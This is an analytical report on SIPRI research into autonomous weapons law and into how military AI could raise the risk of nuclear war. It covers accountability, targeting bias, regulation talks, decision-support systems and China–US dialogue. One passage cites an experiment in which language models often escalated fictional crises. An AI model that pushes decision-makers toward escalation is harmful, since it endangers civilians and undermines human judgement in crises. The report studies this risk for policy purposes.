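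The 2023 study drew on a workshop with 27 legal experts. Most or all agreed that programmers might be able to encode "doubt" about whether a person is a civilian, but only as a safeguard on top of human judgement. Although Britain's foreign ministry paid for the project, the study presented the British reading of IHL as one side of an open dispute. Its main recommendation was that states test their readings against concrete scenarios.

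### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Everyone in the GGE accepts that a machine cannot be held legally responsible. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines how a person or a state would be held responsible for a violation in practice, a question that had been neglected.

Suppose the munition destroys a civilian airport's radar. An engineer compiled the list of signals, an intelligence officer proposed the search area, a commander approved the mission and an operator launched the weapon. To convict any of them of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to connect that person's conduct to a serious violation and prove the required state of mind, which under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally means knowledge and intent. If each of them made a small, honest mistake, perhaps none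 of them committed a war crime. The state could still be responsible, because its responsibility does not depend on convicting an individual.

Boulanin and colleagues had already argued that respecting IHL requires traceability, as well as the ability to foresee and limit a weapon's effects. They suggested recording who decided what and installing an on-board "black box" to store sensor data, communications and decisions. They also wanted states to specify what users must know and do. Without such a standard, an investigator would struggle to show that a commander who set too wide a search area had done anything wrong. *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) likewise argues that regulation of AWS can draw lessons from how international law now assigns responsibility.

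Good records would help an honest investigation, but they would do less for victims if only the army that carried out the attack had a copy. A rule on traceability therefore also needs a rule on who may see the data.

### How bias could lead to an unlawful attack

In August 2025 SIPRI published *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, by Bruun and Marta Bo. Bias here means that a system makes systematically worse or different judgements about some groups of people than about others, which poses a legal danger.

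An army trains software to recognise fighters from drone video of a region where few civilians carry anything that resembles a rifle. The software detects 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian men. The army then uses it in a farming district where men often carry long-handled tools, and the false alarm rate rises to 20 per cent. If 1,000 men pass the camera and 20 are fighters, the software flags 18 of the fighters. It also flags 196 civilians, up from 49 at the old error rate, so more than nine in ten of the men it flags are civilians.

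A commander who orders a strike on everyone on the software's list, without further checks, would breach the duties to do everything feasible to verify targets and to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The violation is the reliance on the list, not the bias itself. The commander's personal guilt would depend partly on whether anyone had warned that the software had never been tested on farmers.

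### Two tiers, and the choice between a treaty and nothing

These legal questions led SIPRI to the two-tiered approach, which would prohibit some AWS and regulate the rest. Its scenario exercise in January 2024 followed the researchers' recommendation from the previous year. In August 2024, *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun 2024) set out pathways and possible elements for such rules.

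Scenarios suit this task because an organiser can change one fact at a time, such as whether the radar stands in a desert or a town, whether the search lasts ten minutes or nine hours, or whether the target is a vehicle or a person. The weapon, or that use of it, belongs in the regulated tier if some combination of limits would make an attack acceptable, and in the prohibited tier if none would. A radar-hunting munition would probably be regulated, with limits on where and how long it may search.

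For the regulated tier, the ICRC (2022) proposes limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It would also restrict the situations in which armies may use AWS, for example to places without civilians, and require effective supervision with the ability to switch the weapon off.

The prohibited tier is more contentious. If it covers only weapons that nobody can aim at a lawful target, it mostly restates IHL. That may help officials and engineers, but it adds few restrictions on any army. A ban on AWS that target people would go further, and its justification would be largely ethical.

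In September 2025 SIPRI published *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard and Goussac, which shifted the focus from the content of rules to the forms they might take. In a 2026 article, *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard draws on that research to argue that diplomats have trapped themselves in a "ban or bust" debate. Governments are in fact weighing how restrictive rules should be, whether to cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm, and the merits of binding treaties, political commitments and continued dialogue. Some want wholesale change because they fear that a modest agreement would prevent a better one. Others would accept guidance or a declaration as a step towards law.

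Blanchard concedes that more openness about these preferences could reveal unexpected agreement or deeper division. The article is persuasive about the range of options, but the choice is not entirely false, because each state must eventually decide whether to accept a binding rule. States that do not want one benefit from prolonged discussion.

### Is existing law enough?

Some governments see no need for new rules because international humanitarian law already covers every weapon. They can also argue that rules written for one technology become outdated, and that a ban might deprive armies of weapons that would spare civilians. Russia has argued that autonomous weapons reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state.

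Bruun replied in a post for the ICRC's law and policy blog that IHL may need clarification on how people and machines should share decisions about force. The disputes described above support this view. A commander told that the law is sufficient still does not know whether "specific military objective" means one radar or any radar of that type. National weapon reviews do not settle such questions either, since so few states are known to conduct them. But states could clarify the law through agreed guidance, without a treaty. SIPRI's legal studies make a strong case for change but a weaker one for any particular legal instrument.

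Campaigners object that a legal test misses what is most wrong with AWS. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes an October 2023 appeal in which the heads of the UN and the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". Human Rights Watch argues that respect for humanity requires compassion, which machines lack, and that widespread unease about these weapons shows that they conflict with the Martens Clause. On this view, perfect accuracy would not remove the objection, because the weapon would still treat a person as a set of data points and nobody would have considered whether to spare that person.

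The criticism is fair to the 2023 study, which left specific ethical questions outside its scope. It is less fair to the joint work with the ICRC, which treats dignity as a separate reason for human control and raises particular concern about AWS aimed at people. Sceptics answer that a weapon without fear or anger may kill fewer civilians, and that opinion surveys have produced mixed results. They might add that artillery crews also kill people they do not see.

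The comparison with artillery weakens the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely degrading, although a gunner chooses the place and time of each attack. The Martens Clause cannot settle the matter, because states dispute whether it creates obligations at all. If governments believe machines should never select people as targets, they will have to agree explicitly to prohibit it.

### Where the talks stand

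Blanchard's article appeared before the CCW's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. According to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments agreed to start developing international rules after 13 years of discussion. Experts have until 2028 to draft an instrument, and the conference did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

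States with very different positions could accept that wording. Russia resisted binding rules, and the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Many other states want a treaty, and in March 2022 a group including Argentina, Costa Rica, Nigeria and the Philippines proposed a roadmap to a new CCW protocol. Supporters of a treaty now have a drafting task and a deadline, but no guarantee that the result will be legally binding.

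Blanchard thought the "ban or bust" debate obscured intermediate outcomes like this one. This outcome also postpones the central dispute, and one government could block the text in 2028 under the consensus rule. Supporters of a treaty could then negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would probably get stronger rules, but without some of the largest military powers, since the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the mine ban.

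In its October resolution, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, provided for dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. The dialogues can cover AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), but they will not by themselves produce binding rules.

SIPRI's record of its events in this diplomacy includes side events at GGE sessions, a webinar on its 2025 policy report and two breakout sessions at the first REAIM summit in 2023. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries paid for the 2020 and 2021 studies, which shows that governments wanted the research. None of this shows that the research changed any government's position or weapons policy. Stronger evidence would be a national directive that adopts one of SIPRI's measures and cites the source, or a draft rule whose sponsor credits the research, but SIPRI's record includes neither.

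The closest documented match to SIPRI's control measures is the ICRC's list of proposed limits, but the ICRC is not a state and helped devise the measures. Similar language in a government's proposal would not prove SIPRI's influence either. SIPRI's researchers took many of the measures from existing military practice and from papers governments had already submitted in Geneva, so a state that appears to be following SIPRI may be repeating an idea of its own.

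## How AI could affect the risk of nuclear war

Even a lawful, accurate weapon under human control can make nuclear war more likely if another government fears that the weapon could destroy its nuclear forces. SIPRI's nuclear researchers study this danger by examining how AI affects strategic stability. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) divide this into crisis stability, which concerns the incentive to strike first, and arms race stability, which concerns the incentive to build more weapons.

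A step that makes a country less likely to fire first in a crisis can also encourage an arms race. China has loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). A larger force is harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so China should have less reason to fire early in a crisis. But advocates of nuclear weapons in the United States now cite China's deployments as a reason to deploy more American warheads.

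### What the 2018–20 project found

Alongside the workshops for its Carnegie-funded project, SIPRI published essays by regional experts in three volumes, on the Euro-Atlantic area, East Asia and South Asia. In June 2020 Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, set out SIPRI's own findings. Machine learning and autonomy, they concluded, could be useful in almost every part of a nuclear force:

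- in early warning, where software could pick out signs of an attack in satellite and radar data
- in command and control, where it could sort information for leaders and help pass on their orders
- in delivery systems, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously
- in conventional weapons and cyber operations that could weaken an opponent's nuclear forces

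Chernavskikh (2024) points out in *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* that the Soviet Union and the United States already built rule-based software into their nuclear command systems during the cold war. Such software identifies a missile launch from sensor data and passes the result to human operators, who confirm it. Engineers can trace each result to a rule that somebody wrote. Machine-learning systems instead learn patterns from examples, which helps them handle unfamiliar data but makes their mistakes harder to explain.

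Boulanin and colleagues thought AI could also make nuclear relations more stable. A weaker state might use AI to improve its nuclear forces, so that a stronger rival could no longer hope to disarm it. They wanted states to jointly explore how AI could help with arms control.

SIPRI's researchers worried most about governments adopting AI too early. They expected armed forces to add AI to nuclear weapons slowly, but warned that competition could tempt a government to use a system before engineers knew how it might fail. A rival's investment in AI, they warned, could also alarm a government long before the technology worked. Still, they found it hard to imagine AI alone setting off a nuclear war, and thought political tension, poor communication and misread signals would matter at least as much.

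The report covers the modernisation plans of all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel, but these governments had disclosed little about AI in their nuclear forces. Boulanin said in SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk* that answers about when and how states would adopt AI could "only be speculative". Four years later, Chernavskikh still had to look for clues in general defence programmes. India's plan for 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites, for example, shows what its nuclear planners might one day have available, but not what they use now.

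Experts in different countries also fear different risks. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have written that China and Russia increasingly worry about American technology for tracking mobile missile launchers. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warns that AI and better sensors could expose the United States' missile submarines. It proposes putting missiles on mobile launchers, the type of weapon that the Chinese researchers expect AI to find. In South Asia, the more pressing problem is that leaders would have little time to assess an attack, because India and Pakistan are neighbours.

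### How AI in conventional forces could lead to nuclear use

Most public debate has been about AI inside nuclear command systems. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) examines AI in conventional forces, because these often share equipment with nuclear ones. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If one side used AI to mount a cyberattack on a satellite that served both purposes, it could escalate the conflict unintentionally, because the other side might respond as if its nuclear forces were under attack. The paper describes three main ways military AI could cause unintended escalation, and supports them mostly with reasoning, along with a few historical cases and one experiment.

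One way AI could raise the risk of nuclear war is by shortening the time for decisions. An army that uses an AI decision-support system may find targets and plan attacks faster, which pushes its opponent to react faster too. Both then have less time to notice a mistake. The danger is greatest for states prepared to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Russia and the United States can do this, and they own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that SIPRI believes are on high alert.

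Chernavskikh and Palayer see less danger from China and India, which have promised not to use nuclear weapons first and typically store warheads away from their launchers. This is less reassuring than it was, because SIPRI now thinks both countries may occasionally keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime.

Time pressure is an old problem that AI could make worse. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The BrahMos had AI-based guidance, but its supersonic speed and the short distance are enough to explain the short warning.

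Su and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also give leaders more time to think. If software recognises a launch one minute sooner, a president has one more minute to decide. The benefit depends on whether the armed forces use that minute to check the warning or to prepare to fire earlier.

### Why a warning needs checking

The value of that minute is easier to see with numbers. The following example is an illustration and does not come from SIPRI.

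Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of quiet days. Over a million days, one would expect a single attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore:

(0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

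About one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the system seems almost perfect. Raising its detection rate to 100 per cent would hardly change that share, because nearly all the alarms occur on days when there is no attack.

Checking with a second system helps far more. If that system has the same error rates and also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about one in two. If a third does too, the chance rises to 99.9 per cent. Each check takes time, and these figures hold only if the systems fail independently. If all three use the same software or were trained on the same simulated attacks, they may all make the same mistake.

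The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand. After a single alarm, the odds of a real attack would then be roughly even. Software that exaggerated a rival's hostility could therefore make a false alarm much more dangerous, even if the sensors stayed the same.

### Opaque advice and vulnerable weapons

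The second danger that Chernavskikh and Palayer describe is that advice from an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) could incline leaders to act. Such systems may describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend a response. They can be very good at predicting where a missile will land, because it obeys physical laws. They have much more difficulty predicting whether a rival is bluffing, and there have been too few nuclear crises to provide much training data. It is also hard for leaders to challenge a conclusion if they cannot see how the software reached it.

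People's tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically, known as automation bias, long predates modern AI. But many systems are now more opaque and can answer questions in fluent language, so users may overestimate how reliable the answers are. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite an experiment that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024, in which language models often escalated fictional crises. The experiment is weak evidence about a real crisis today, because the models are long out of date and making decisions in a game differs from summarising intelligence for a president.

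The two researchers also point to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to report what proved to be a false warning of an American missile attack. They write that AI, at least for now, cannot exercise doubt as he did. This is too strong, since a program that did the calculation above would also treat a single alarm as doubtful. A better objection is that nobody could test its assessments against a record of real nuclear attacks. People are not reliably cautious either, as the crew of the USS Vincennes showed when they misread correct data. An AI-DSS could steady a crisis if it showed frightened officers evidence they had overlooked that no attack was under way. For that to work, its users would need other sources to compare it with, and Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest training operators to question its recommendations and cross-check them against several systems.

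Autonomous conventional weapons could also threaten a state's second-strike capability. AI-assisted surveillance might find mobile missile launchers, and autonomous weapons might then destroy them. A government that expected this could be tempted to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them, while its opponent might become bolder. States have feared counterforce attacks since the nuclear arms race began. AI could make these attacks more effective or, just as importantly, lead governments to believe they are.

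Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, because an attacker would still need to destroy submarines, silo fields and many air bases. The smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. AI might also help these countries, for instance by warning them earlier of an attack on their launchers, but their rivals would probably be developing better ways to find those launchers at the same time.

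### When a conventional attack hits nuclear forces

In Operation Spider Web in June 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones, trained with the help of AI, to attack airfields across Russia. Each drone reportedly cost at most a few thousand dollars. Ukraine appeared to be aiming at the aircraft that had been launching cruise missiles at it, but an estimated 10 to 13 of the bombers it disabled could also carry nuclear weapons.

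*Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan 2026) uses the attack to show how a state without nuclear weapons can affect relations between those that have them. Russia had to judge whether Ukraine had meant to weaken Russian nuclear forces and whether Western governments had helped. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to aggression by a non-nuclear state that has the support of a nuclear-armed state. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but officials did not.

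The case supports SIPRI's concern that cheap conventional weapons can now reach nuclear forces. It also shows that such an attack need not lead to nuclear use. Russia could absorb the loss because it has many other ways to retaliate, but a state with only a few dozen launchers might have reacted differently.

Wan also worries about operations in space, computer networks and the media, where states have little shared experience of what counts as a serious attack. During the India–Pakistan fighting, mainstream media in both countries broadcast AI-generated stories of military successes. India's chief of defence staff said countering false news took up 15 per cent of the armed forces' time. Both governments nevertheless took steps to avoid escalation.

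Wan wants states to work through such scenarios together and update their agreements for managing crises. Norway and Russia did this in 2021, when they extended an agreement on incidents at sea to cover deep-sea vehicles. The same year, Russia and the United States began discussing putting nuclear command systems off limits to cyber operations. These examples are more useful than Wan's broader request that states "revisit" strategic stability, because they involve a rule that governments could change.

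### Why a "human in the loop" is not enough

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted some form of human control over nuclear weapons. In a 2022 working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. More than 60 countries, including those three and Pakistan, endorsed a non-binding document from the September 2024 REAIM summit that repeated this wording. China did not, but in November 2024 Chinese President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of October 2025, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position.

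The statement by Xi and Biden covers only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president could comply with it while having one minute to accept or reject an attack plan written by software. A promise that also covered actions that inform the decision could extend to early warning and the advice a leader receives.

Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, consider the "human in the loop" principle worthwhile but insufficient. It does not cover the conventional systems that could start a nuclear crisis. Governments have also not explained which actions people must perform themselves. An operator may trust the software too much or too little. In the illustration above, a person who approves a response after a single alarm is in the loop but has no good reason to believe the attack is real.

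The researchers propose that all nine states first accept the general principle. The states would then identify the systems in which AI worries them most and agree on specific limits, which they could revise as the technology changed. The researchers compare this with the two-tiered approach to autonomous weapons. They also suggest hotlines for AI incidents and, among friendly states, common standards for testing. In their later report, Su and colleagues add that governments could begin talks with the danger of basing a launch on AI-generated warnings.

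Verification is the main obstacle. Adding AI to a missile or a command system does not necessarily change how it looks, and SIPRI's researchers concede that states will almost never allow the access inspectors would need. A government that suspects its rivals of cheating has little reason to restrain itself.

Giving up launch on warning would avoid part of this problem, because leaders would have more time to check an alarm whatever software they used, and rivals would benefit without having to inspect that software. But Su and colleagues find that states seem to be holding on to such postures more firmly. Existing treaties offer little help. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In May, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

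### The China–USA talks

China and the United States have begun to discuss AI more regularly. *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (Saalman and Su, 2026) compares the recent summits with those of the Biden years. Foreign-policy officials dominated Biden's meetings with Xi in 2023 and 2024. Trade officials and company executives played a much larger part when President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington on 24 September. At the September summit, the two governments gave priority to a hotline for reporting AI incidents and set a November deadline for a technical dialogue.

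It is unclear whether that dialogue took place on time. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries had launched a new AI dialogue, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But six days later the November talks were still to come, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

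Saalman and Su think the new participants have helped the summits deal with more concrete measures. Outside SIPRI, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also favour practical talks. They want the talks to remain an exchange of technical practices and not try to reach an arms-control deal. Such an exchange could make AI systems more reliable, including some that armed forces use.

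The hotline would not by itself settle what role AI may play in nuclear forces. Bessent has described it as a way for each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its AI models. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would answer the hotline or what would happen after a warning. In a missile alert, the two countries' leaders and military commanders would most need to talk, and a hotline between economic officials would help little unless it could reach them within minutes.
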